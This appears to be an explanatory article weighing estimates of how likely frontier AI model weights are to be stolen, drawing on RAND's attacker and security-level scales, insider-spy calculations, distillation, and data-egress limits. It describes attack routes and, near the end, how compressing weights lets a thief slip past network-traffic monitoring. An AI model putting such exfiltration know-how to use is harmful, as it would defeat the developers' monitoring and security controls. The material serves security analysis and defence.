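# Estimates of the probability that frontier AI model weights will be stolen

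## What an estimate of weight theft measures

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers keep the weights of their frontier models (models that match or exceed the most capable of their time) on guarded servers, and let most customers use the models only through a website or a programming interface. Security researchers, forecasters and outside reviewers have tried to estimate how likely it is that someone will obtain a copy of such weights without permission. Their estimates are relevant to how much a developer should spend on protecting the weights. They also matter to the debate over open release, where a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, because withholding them achieves less if they will be stolen anyway.

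Two estimates can look far apart simply because they answer different questions, so the terms need settling before the numbers.

### The file and its copies

When a language model receives a prompt, the computer turns the words into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the multipliers and the added terms in that series. They start at useless values, and training adjusts them in small steps, using an enormous amount of text, until the results are good.

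Training a frontier model is expensive, which makes its weights worth stealing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that supplied much of the vocabulary in this field, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Besides computing power, the thief needs the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation, which it may be possible to work out from the weights.

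Weight files are large. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released openly in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives its download size as 1.56 terabytes. The download page for Kimi K3's successor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the same number of weights. File size also depends on the precision at which the developer stores each weight. At 16 bits each, 2.8 trillion weights take up 5.6 terabytes, and at 4 bits they take up 1.4. Outsiders have to guess the size of closed models, but RAND passed on an estimate for GPT-4 that was also in the terabytes.

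RAND considers this size an advantage for the defender, since a large transfer is easier to notice or block than a small one. The advantage is limited, because copying 1.56 terabytes over two months requires only about 300 kilobytes a second, which a household internet connection can manage. Size protects the weights only where the developer restricts outgoing data, which is why RAND's stricter security levels call for hardware that limits the output rate.

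Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, and the developer, which still has its own file, may not know that the copy exists. In an interview published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND report, said that the developer cannot monitor how the stolen copy is used, because its monitoring covers only its own service, and that the thief can remove the model's trained-in refusals with some further training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that the thief could then redistribute the unrestricted version at scale. Legal demands to take a model down are more effective when it is so large that its users must rent space in commercial data centres, according to the US telecommunications agency NTIA, but a government with its own data centres can ignore them.

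### What does not count as weight theft

Weight theft has several neighbours, and it is easy to run them together:

- Weight theft: an outsider or an insider obtains a usable copy of the weights without permission.
- Leak: weights that a developer gave to a limited group become public without its consent. RAND counts one such case among the most capable models of their time, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.
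- Unauthorised access: somebody uses a model without permission, for instance through another person's account, but never obtains the file.
- Distillation: somebody trains another model on the answers of the target model and ends up with an imitation.
- Theft of training methods: somebody learns how the developer builds its models, without taking a model.

RAND lists distillation as a way to steal a model. A forecaster who also counts distillation as theft should give a higher probability than one who counts only theft of the weights themselves.

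Training methods differ from weights in what they are worth to a thief and in how they leak. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, explain that a stolen weight file gives its holder immediate use of one model. A stolen method is worth little to anyone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but a well-equipped thief can use it to improve every model it trains afterwards. Methods are also harder to guard, because they are in code, documents and people's heads, and some are short enough to pass on in a conversation. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, compares a kilobyte of important know-how with two terabytes of weights. A developer could easily lose the know-how without losing the weights, so news that a company's secrets have leaked is only weak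 evidence that its weights have.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It then described five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand attacks in the class with the same number.

| Attacker class | Team | Duration | Budget | Matching security level |
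|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops them |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely stops them |
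| OC4: standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely stops most |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: can plausibly claim to stop most |

The budgets cover a single operation and leave out what the attacker already has. A state agency begins with hacking tools, intercepted communications and legal cover that took years to build, so the gap between OC3 and OC4 is wider than the tenfold difference in budget suggests. RAND says that the most capable states can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but that only a handful of targets get OC5 operations. A forecast of theft by a state is therefore partly a forecast of whether some government wants the model badly enough to make it one of those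 few targets.

RAND put insiders and criminal gangs together in OC3 because robust defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. A company at level 3 should therefore be able to withstand both a disgruntled researcher and a gang, but not a foreign intelligence service. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays from the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were rated "at or just below level 3", which means they have roughly this degree of protection.

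No security level guarantees that a theft will never happen. RAND describes systems at the first four levels as "likely" to thwart attacks of the matching class, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. Dean defines a developer as meeting a given level if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by the matching class to steal frontier weights in under two months. If ten such attempts took place and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real attempts are not independent, since the defender repairs what it notices and the attacker learns from failure. Even so, a theft forecast has to cover all attempts, not just the single attempt that a security level describes.

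RAND also listed 38 ways an attacker could get closer to the weights, in nine groups. Four of the groups are ordinary computer intrusion: running hostile code on the developer's machines, misusing staff credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system through a faulty setting or a badly protected copy. The other five are weaknesses specific to AI software, eavesdropping and similar access to networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting job candidates.

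The experts scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each route would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company with defences at SL1. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker nearer to the weights, even if it did not reach them on its own, so the scores are not probabilities of theft. Eight of the routes looked infeasible for every attacker below OC4. The experts agreed far more about the weaker attackers than about OC4 and OC5, which makes the scores less useful for forecasting theft by a state.

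### Five things an estimate has to fix

A claim such as "there is a 30% chance of weight theft" can be checked only if it specifies whose weights are stolen, who steals them, by when, whether partial or older models count, and whether the theft must become public. Many statements are looser than Dean's definition of a security level, which covers most of these details by specifying frontier weights, a class of attacker and a two-month limit.

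An estimate can cover theft from one named company or from any member of a group. If each of four developers faces a 10% chance of weight theft in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of a theft from at least one of them is 34%. Both figures describe the same state of security, but the second will rise if a fifth, careless company starts developing frontier models, even if nothing changes at the other four.

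Questions differ just as much in who counts as the thief. A question about theft by "a state" excludes criminal gangs, and one about theft by China also excludes other states, such as Russia. An employee who copies the weights before leaving for a rival counts under "any theft" but not under "a cyberattack". If that employee was secretly working for a foreign government, the answer to a question about theft by states depends on whether anyone discovers the connection.

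Forecasts with different deadlines can be roughly compared by converting them to annual chances. If the chance of at least one theft is the same each year, *r*, the chance over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A 50% chance over five years is then equivalent to about 13% a year. The annual chance is surely not exactly constant, since hacking tools and defences both change, but a forecast for 2027 cannot be compared with one for 2030 without some such conversion.

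An estimate also depends on what the thief has to get. Part of a weight file may be useless on its own, but an older model works as well as it ever did. Whether its theft matters depends on the worry. When Rodriguez asked about this, Nevo said that for competition between countries, a stolen model loses value as better ones appear, though the theft might still be worth years of progress. Nevo was more concerned about somebody using a model to do something terrible. A model capable of that stays capable of it after its developer has moved on to a better one. A question that counts only the newest flagship model will miss the theft of an older model that is still dangerous.

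The rule that a theft counts as confirmed only if the developer or a government has publicly acknowledged it probably affects the estimate most. There is good reason to think that many thefts would never be acknowledged. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Nevo's example of a slow discovery is the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers, by most accounts Russian, hid a backdoor in a software company's updates. They had about 14 months of undetected access to their victims, including Microsoft and several US government departments, and outsiders still do not know exactly what they took. A year without a confirmed theft is therefore much weaker evidence about how often thefts happen than about how often they are confirmed.

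For these reasons, "a state will copy some leading model by the end of 2030" and "a developer will announce a theft this year" can have very different probabilities, though both would fit under the same headline. Dean reports a poll of security professionals on the first kind of question, whether a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030. Suppose, for illustration, that in each year from 2027 there is a 20% chance that some state copies a model from at least one leading developer. The chance of at least one such theft over the four years to the end of 2030 is then 59%. If developers announce only one in ten of these thefts within the same year, the chance of an announcement in any one year is about 2%. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because a developer might also announce a theft by a criminal or an employee, or an older theft it had only just discovered. A forecaster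 could therefore consistently answer 59% to the first question and 3% to the second.

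## The view that a state will probably steal frontier weights

Many people who work on AI security expect a state to copy a leading developer's weights within a few years, whether or not anyone announces it. They include a former member of Anthropic's security team and most of the security professionals Dean polled for AI 2027. Others, such as Nevo and several former US officials, claim only that a capable state could do it if it tried hard. Concluding that a state probably will requires further assumptions about how often states try and how much they are willing to spend.

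### Why a capable state could succeed

The argument starts from the value of the weights. Nevo points out that stealing them saves a thief the cost of the chips, data and engineering that went into training. Commercial value alone would attract thieves, but RAND also expected the models to matter for national security, which in 2024 was largely a prediction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in the *lock down the labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States had to prepare for its adversaries to "wake up to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work as well as people). He expected AI to become the top priority of every intelligence agency.

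Events since then have made this more plausible. Faisal reports that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies were a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A model that can find such weaknesses would be very valuable to any agency that intercepts communications. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA. It also quotes the head of Strider, a company that tracks state espionage, who thinks that foreign spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries.

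The next step in the argument is that the most capable states can make many attempts. Each runs more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, so it doesn't have to choose between AI companies and other targets. As an example of how hacking operations overlap, Nevo noted that while the SolarWinds hackers were at work, China was separately using a flaw in SolarWinds software to get into several US agencies.

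A company that falls short of level 4 on Dean's scale has, by definition, more than a 5% chance of losing its weights to a single OC4 attempt. If states make six such attempts a year across all the leading developers, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one theft is 26% a year and 71% over four years. If each attempt has only a 1% chance, the four-year figure falls to 21%. Outsiders don't know the number of attempts or the success rate, so people who accept every step of the argument can still reach very different estimates.

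Defenders also have to close every route, because "security is roughly a weakest link kind of game", as Nevo puts it. They usually respond by stacking several defences. If three layers each fail one time in ten, independently, an attacker gets through all of them one time in a thousand. But states collect zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Chinese rules require any researcher or organisation with a footprint in the country to report the flaws they find to the government, and Nevo says the government passes them on to its hackers. An attacker with 50 or 100 zero-days may have one for each layer, in which case the layers no longer fail independently.

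States may know kinds of attack that defenders have never heard of. Researchers at IBM discovered a code-breaking method called differential cryptanalysis in the mid-1970s. According to IBM, the NSA already knew about it and persuaded the company to keep it secret. Academic cryptographers found it only in the late 1980s, and most earlier encryption methods turned out to be vulnerable to it.

The weakest-link argument is only partly right, because an attacker has to get into the network, move through it, reach the weights, and send them out without anyone stopping the transfer. One weak point may be enough to get through each stage, but the attacker has to get through all of them. Using zero-days is also expensive. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, explained in a February 2024 talk that each use risks exposing the flaw,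 and that a replacement can cost millions of dollars. Ladish thinks advanced states can get into almost any target, but have to choose their targets carefully because of the expense.

Experts disagree greatly about how to weigh these considerations. Some that Nevo's team consulted thought standard industry practice would stop even the most capable states, while others thought no physically possible defence would. Nevo rejects the first view because too many well-defended organisations have lost data, and the second because states have failed to get some of the secrets they wanted.

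### Why protection comes late

People who expect theft think developers could not secure their weights quickly, even once the danger became obvious. Ladish took from RAND's work that some of the research needed for security level 5 might take as long as five years, and guessed that reaching that level would use up about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that paid this much would fall behind rivals that did not. Ladish concluded that the market would get companies to level 3, perhaps some to level 4, and almost certainly none to level 5.

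Lisa Thiergart, who helps lead a cross-industry group of about 40 people trying to make SL5 possible, was similarly pessimistic. In a talk published as *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), she estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops. SL5 would require cooperation between developers, cloud companies and the government, as well as a radically simpler computing system, since every added component is another thing to attack. She thought the effort was "probably about three years late", though not hopeless. She also argued that models would still need protection if China caught up, partly because other states with strong hacking capabilities would still want them.

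Former officials have made similar complaints. Brianna Rosen, who served on the White House National Security Council, told the Financial Times that the protection at OpenAI and Anthropic was "well below what you need" against a state like China, according to Faisal. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies' spending on cybersecurity doesn't match how they talk about the risks, and that the government should require them to do more. *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*, from the AI newsletter Transformer, likewise blames competition for making security a lower priority.

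Rosen and Neuberger have seen more of state hacking than most outside commentators, so their view that the defences are too weak deserves a lot of weight. Their statements are about vulnerability, though, and don't give a probability of theft, which also depends on what the attackers choose to do.

### The AI 2027 security forecast

Dean's supplement to AI 2027, published in April 2025, forecasts when a state will steal frontier weights. It follows a fictional leading US company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese counterpart, DeepCent. Dean splits RAND's security levels into one scale for weights and another for training secrets. The supplement also estimates how many employees have access to the most valuable secrets and how many of those employees are leaking them to the other side.

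| Date | Weight security level, OpenBrain | Weight security level, DeepCent | OpenBrain staff with access to key secrets | Compromised staff among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 0 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 1 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 3 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 4 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 4 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 0 |

In this timeline, the US company stays at level 2 through 2025 because around a thousand employees work with the weights, and the company gains more from giving them access than from locking the weights away. In 2026 its models begin to speed up AI research noticeably, which makes a lead of about six months over China worth protecting. The company then reaches level 3 by restricting the fast connections out of its data centres.

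In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the most advanced US model, in early 2027. The US government finds out within a month and helps the company improve its security, which reaches security level 4 by August and level 5 by December. Dean assumes that getting from level 3 to level 5 takes about twelve months, even as a top government priority. China reaches level 5 a few months earlier because it has already moved its AI work into one heavily guarded zone.

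Dean forecast that the leading US company would be at level 3 in December 2026. According to the reviews reported that month, OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below that level, so the forecast was about right or slightly generous. The theft is set in early 2027, which is still in the future. Dean presents it as an event in a scenario and gives it no probability, so the supplement should not be read as a forecast that China will more likely than not steal a model then.

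AI 2027's account of the recovery after the theft is more speculative than its account of the theft itself. Ten people whom Dean asked at a security forecasting session put the chance at 46.9% that, if a state stole the weights in 2027, the US government would discover it within a month. They gave a 41.5% chance that Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, or a cluster of similar size would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean adjusted both figures upwards because AI progresses faster and the government pays more attention in the scenario. Anyone who thinks the scenario moves too fast therefore has reason to doubt that SL5 arrives in 2027. The theft requires only a company at SL3 and a state that wants its model, and neither depends on such rapid progress.

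### What the workshop poll measured

Dean describes a "strong consensus" on state theft among experts at a workshop on 16 November 2024 at FAR.Labs, an AI safety office in Berkeley. Of the 30 participants, 27 responded to the statement that a state "will most likely steal frontier AI model weights from a US company before 2030". Twenty-one agreed (78%), four were neutral, and two disagreed.

The participants did not give probabilities, so the 78% who agreed cannot be read as a 78% chance of theft. Someone who thinks the chance is 55% and someone who is certain would both tick "agree". Suppose that everyone who agreed would put the probability at 50% or more, the neutral participants at 50%, and the other two somewhere between 0 and 50%. The group's average could then be anywhere from 46% to 89%. Over the five years or so between the workshop and 2030, that corresponds to an annual rate of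 roughly 11% to 35%.

The question was also broad, covering theft by any state from any US company with frontier weights, whether or not anyone acknowledged it. People who go to AI security workshops probably worry more about AI security than other security professionals do, which would push the result upwards, but they have also thought about this problem more than most of their colleagues. With 27 anonymous participants, there is no good way to separate these effects. The poll is decent evidence that people close to the problem in late 2024 thought theft by a state more likely than not, but it can't distinguish a 55% chance from an 85% chance.

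Seventeen of the same 27 participants agreed that no company would successfully implement SL5 for its weights unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped. Fifteen disagreed that the government could get a whole frontier developer to SL5 in under six months, even if it made AI security its top defence priority and spent more than $100 billion, while six thought it could.

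### Spies among the staff

An insider avoids many of the obstacles that a hacker faces. The chance that a company has at least one compromised employee rises quickly with the number of staff, even if nearly all of them are trustworthy. If each employee has the same independent chance of being compromised, the risk accumulates across employees as an annual risk does across years. Dean uses a rate that starts at 0.5% and peaks at 1%. Among 200 employees, the chance of at least one spy or coerced person is 63% at the lower rate and 87% at the higher. Among a thousand, at least one is almost certain even at the lower rate.

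Nevo made a similar calculation about theft itself. Nevo argued that no chief executive has 50 employees who can each be trusted with 98% confidence not to steal the weights. Even if one did, and gave all 50 full access, the chance that at least one would leak the weights would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Nevo chose the 2% to make a point about trust and did not derive it from data. With Dean's 0.5% instead, the chance would be about 22%.

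A small forecasting session, held over Zoom in January 2025, produced a somewhat lower figure than Dean's starting rate implies. Participants gave a 51% chance that 200 top AI researchers in a US government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the project selected staff to avoid this. They gave about 32% for a Chinese project. A 51% chance corresponds to a rate of 0.36% per person. Today's companies select their staff much less strictly than such a project would, so their rate is probably higher.

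The assumption that employees are compromised independently is questionable, and dropping it could lower or raise the estimate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that foreign services have not infiltrated a particular company, and a 50% chance that they have compromised 1% of its staff. The average rate is still 0.5%, but the chance of at least one spy among 200 people drops from 63% to 43%. Recruiting in clusters, as when one spy brings in friends, also lowers the chance. But an intelligence service might instead aim to place one good source in every important company and then stop, because each further approach risks exposure. If it always succeeded, one employee in 200 would be compromised at each of these companies, and the chance of at least one spy among the 200 would be 100%.

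The evidence for the 0.5% is thin. Dean calls it roughly consistent with the rate of spies among the thousand most important employees of the Manhattan Project, but cites no source for the count. The known Soviet spies at the Los Alamos laboratory include the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass, and Oscar Seborer, a technician whom historians first publicly identified in 2019. Five in a thousand is therefore the right order of magnitude if one counts every known spy, but a machinist probably wasn't among the thousand most important employees. The whole project employed well over 100,000 people, and dividing the known spies by that number would give a rate a hundred times lower. Any unidentified spies would raise the rate.

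The rate at an AI company could also differ from the wartime rate. Several of the atomic spies sympathised with communism, and a Chinese recruiter today might find fewer people with comparable convictions. But the wartime project could vet its staff in ways that companies cannot. Ladish points out that hiring laws limit what a company may ask candidates, and Thiergart considers US security clearance too slow for the industry. Recruiters also don't need ideological allies. Nevo described how they invent a cause that suits the target, such as making AI available to everyone, and how some governments jail or torture relatives to force people to cooperate. The historical comparison is good evidence that the rate isn't zero, but it gives little reason to prefer 0.5% to 0.2% or 1%.

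A more important limitation is that a compromised employee may not be able to steal the weights. Dean counts an employee as compromised if they are leaking sensitive information, mainly training secrets, which may require no access to the weights. If each compromised employee had a one-in-five chance of getting out a usable copy, the chance of theft through 200 employees at a compromise rate of 0.5% would be 18%, not 63%. Nobody knows whether one in five is too high or too low, and the true figure depends on how the company stores its weights. Nevo recommends arrangements that prevent any single person or small group from copying them. A spy could still help outside hackers by describing the company's systems, so the insider and hacking routes are not entirely separate.

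### One theft or several

In AI 2027, China steals only one model, and readers disagreed about whether this was realistic. The argument for a single theft is that discovery puts the victim on guard. The US company further restricts outgoing data, the government helps look for spies, and another theft would take months to prepare, while the scenario's new models arrive only months apart. The stolen model also puts China just two or three months behind, so it would gain less from a second theft.

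The case for repeated theft is at least as good. Developers may come to rely less on model size and more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Smaller or more compressed files would be easier to move, so limits on outgoing data would protect them less. The scenario also includes only three main US models before the company reaches level 5, so a state that stole two would have most of them.

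If the company doesn't notice a theft, the route stays open and the thief can come back for the next model, so thefts might come in clusters. The participants in Dean's session thought it slightly more likely than not that the US government would fail to discover a theft within a month. A forecast of a 50% chance of at least one theft by 2030 is compatible with one stolen model or with a state that quietly copies every new one. The second possibility would do far more to keep a rival at the frontier.

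### Whether it has already happened

Some people think that a state has already stolen frontier weights. Ladish said in the February 2024 talk, "I expect it has already happened," because most AI companies seemed to be between levels 2 and 3, well short of what would stop a capable state, and because most attacks by states never become public. When lists of the NSA's targets leaked, most of the entries did not match any publicly known breach.

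Gladstone AI, a company that has advised the US government on AI risks, reached a similar conclusion in an April 2025 report. According to the summary in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025), Chinese spying and interception "probably already provide access" to critical intellectual property, including model weights. Neither Gladstone nor Ladish gave a number, only words such as "probably" and "expect". The closest estimate is from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who is 90% sure that there are Chinese spies at OpenAI and Anthropic, as the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reported in October 2026. A company with a thousand well-placed employees would reach that probability if each had only a 0.23% chance of being a spy, less than half of Dean's starting rate. Coxon's estimate is of infiltration, and is only weak evidence about whether any spy has taken a model.

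Ladish's reasons show that a theft could have happened without anyone hearing of it, but not that one probably did. They are also in some tension with each other. States that have to choose their targets carefully need a strong motive, yet Ladish thought that the models of early 2024 were not powerful enough for their theft to be a catastrophe. A state might reasonably have used its best zero-days elsewhere. This objection is weaker now because the models have become much more valuable.

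Edouard Harris of Gladstone told The Washington Times (2024) that a security official at an AI company was not worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the company's work had appeared in China. Harris and his colleague Jeremie Harris found this baffling, since the official was assuming that thieves would reveal what they had stolen. A state could use a copied model for hacking or research without releasing it to the public.

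Their objection is right, but it only limits how reassuring the lack of any sign of a stolen model is. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a theft has occurred, and that one thief in five would have given itself away by now. Having seen no such sign, the forecaster should lower the estimate to 44%. Someone who started at 10% should lower theirs to about 8%.

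## The view that theft is less likely than it looks

Few people argue publicly that frontier weights are safe from states. Two of the 27 participants in Dean's workshop poll disagreed that a state would probably steal them, but they answered anonymously. Most sceptical arguments come from people who think weights need protection but doubt one step in the case for theft. Some doubt that a thief would gain much, or think there are easier ways to get a similar model. Others work on keeping such large files from leaving a data centre. No theft has been confirmed, which is consistent with these doubts but also with a theft that stayed secret.

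### What a thief would gain

Selling access to a stolen model would probably not be profitable. Dave Banerjee argues this in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post, using Russia as an example. Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices, and OpenAI spreads its costs over far more customers. A stolen model that had not yet been released might sell for a while, but Banerjee expects that its developer would then release its own best model and win the customers back.

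A public seller would also be easy to catch. Banerjee suggests that developers train a secret passphrase into a model so that they can check whether a suspicious service is running their weights. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) hid a 128-bit code in one layer of a model. The code was long enough to record where and when a particular copy was in use, and they could still read it without errors after further training. They did not test whether a thief who knew about the code could remove it.

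Selling the weights to another government looks only a little better. Banerjee thinks a buyer might pay more than $100 million, but doubts the weights are worth that much. The buyer would have the same trouble making money from them, and could download an open model a few months behind the frontier for free. The buyer also wouldn't learn much from the weights about building the next model, unless the developer had trained the model on internal documents that describe its methods.

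These are good arguments that theft for profit is unlikely, but they are much weaker when the thief is a state that wants to use the model itself. Banerjee lists surveillance and weapons development among the possible motives. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic suggested that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to China's army and its Ministry of State Security. A state could use a stolen model in the same way, even if it made no money from it.

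Even a state needs chips to run a stolen model, and China is short of them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the US and China, cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. That would make it hard to offer a large stolen model to the public, but a hacking unit needs far fewer chips. A 1.56-terabyte file, the size of Kimi K3's, fits in the memory of about 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each, plus a few more for working memory. According to the same paper, Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their flagship models on restricted US chips in Southeast Asian data centres. A government whose companies can find enough chips to train those models can find enough to run a stolen one. The shortage also makes finished weights more attractive, because training a model takes far more computing power than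 running it for a small group of users.

Models also age quickly, so a thief may end up with one that others have already surpassed. Nevo answered that a dangerous model stays dangerous. For hacking, ageing is better seen as a reason to steal early, because the software flaws a model finds are useful to an attacker only until somebody fixes them. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and reported that the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to the model, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A state with a stolen copy that month could have searched for the same bugs before they were fixed, but many would have been gone a year later.

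Banerjee sees "decent value" in stealing an unreleased model if it speeds up AI research. If such a model made a company's research five times as fast, a thief could use it to catch up. The chip shortage is a stronger objection here, since AI research needs chips for experiments as well as for running the model. But such a target now exists. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the theft of this internal model would be "extremely bad".

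How much a low value deters theft depends on what the theft costs. Suppose a copy is worth $100 million to a state, the price that Banerjee mentions. An OC4 operation, which costs up to $10 million on RAND's scale, is then worth trying if it has a 10% chance of success. An OC5 operation that uses its full budget of $1 billion isn't worth it even if success is certain. The real thresholds are higher because an operation also uses up zero-days and risks diplomatic damage if the state is caught. Still, a modest value protects a company mainly when only an OC5 operation could get through its defences. The reviewers who rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 did not think either company was close to that.

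### Cheaper ways to get a similar model

A state can wait for an open model to catch up instead of stealing a closed one. In August 2026, Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the best open models were about six months behind the closed frontier, and noted that the gap had been stable for several years. The Decoder reported that the UK AI Security Institute found a gap of a few months in cybersecurity. If the gap is six months and a state needs four months to steal a newly released model, it gets the model only about two months before it could download a similar one.

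Some researchers think that the gap matters even less for hacking. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos, Fortune (2026) reported their view that smaller, cheaper open models might already be able to do much of what it could. The security firm AISLE had studied several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to demonstrate the model. Recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it in a large program and combining it with others into an attack, which Anthropic says Mythos can do by itself. State hackers can do some of that work themselves, though, so a weaker model may be enough for them, while an amateur would gain more from the stronger one.

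Distillation is another substitute for stealing weights. According to The Decoder, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A company that loses some of these accounts can open others, whereas a state that uses a zero-day to steal weights may not be able to use it again.

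But Brown and colleagues note that models trained this way usually perform significantly worse than the original. Distillation also requires chips. In its announcement of the accusations, Anthropic argued that recent Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on American models' capabilities, and that extracting them at scale required advanced chips. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter export controls, so its view of how much they rely on copying warrants some caution. If Anthropic is right, distillation has been a good enough substitute for stealing weights to keep Chinese developers within several months of the frontier, which supports the sceptics.

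American developers are trying to close this route, which is a problem for the sceptics' argument. Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as it closes the route, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Stricter checks on customers and defences against distillation make it harder to use a model without its safeguards, but a thief with the weights avoids these measures.

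Anthropic's defences against distillation include having a smaller model paraphrase the text Claude writes between its uses of other software, so that imitators have less of its reasoning to learn from. In Anthropic's tests, the defences clearly reduced what an imitator gained in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. The company called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them, so distillation remains a real alternative to theft for now.

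That could change within the period the forecasts cover. Anthropic thinks the US could gain a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped both distillation and illicit access to chips. A stolen model would then stay ahead for two to four times as long as it would with a six-month lead. The paper also says Chinese developers seem to be keeping more of their best models private, although Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 two months after the paper came out. If other developers stop releasing weights, states without a strong AI industry of their own will have only older models to download.

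A state's companies can distil American models while its intelligence services try to steal the weights. Substitutes such as distilled models make stolen weights less valuable, which should reduce the number of attempts and the money behind them, but a leading state runs enough operations to keep trying.

### Large files and narrow connections

The best technical argument for scepticism is that weights are hard to move. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that language models write, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over its network, however they broke in. Developers have begun to apply this principle. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, reported that Anthropic had restricted outgoing network traffic when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4.

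If a model's weights take up 10 terabytes and an attacker inside the network can send out 100 gigabytes a day unnoticed, the transfer takes 100 days. At 10 gigabytes a day it takes 1,000 days, well beyond the year that RAND allows for an OC4 operation, and the model would be long out of date. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centres, so 100 gigabytes would be a large amount to hide. Assuming a 10-terabyte file also favours the defender, since Kimi K3's weights would take only 16 days to send at 100 gigabytes a day.

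Each extra day gives the defender another chance to notice. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the chance of detection, *p*, is the same every day, so an attacker who needs *T* days finishes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. Applied to the 10-terabyte example at 100 gigabytes a day, this gives the following chances of success for an attacker who has already reached the weights:

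| Chance of detection per day | Full file (100 days) | Compressed 16-fold (about 6 days) | Compressed 100-fold (1 day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 37% | 94% | 99% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 73% | 95% |

The size of the weights file is a strong defence only if the company monitors its network traffic well. If the chance of detection is 0.1% a day, as Brown and colleagues assume for a careful attacker, even the 100-day transfer usually succeeds. At 5% a day, it almost never succeeds unless the attacker can compress the file.

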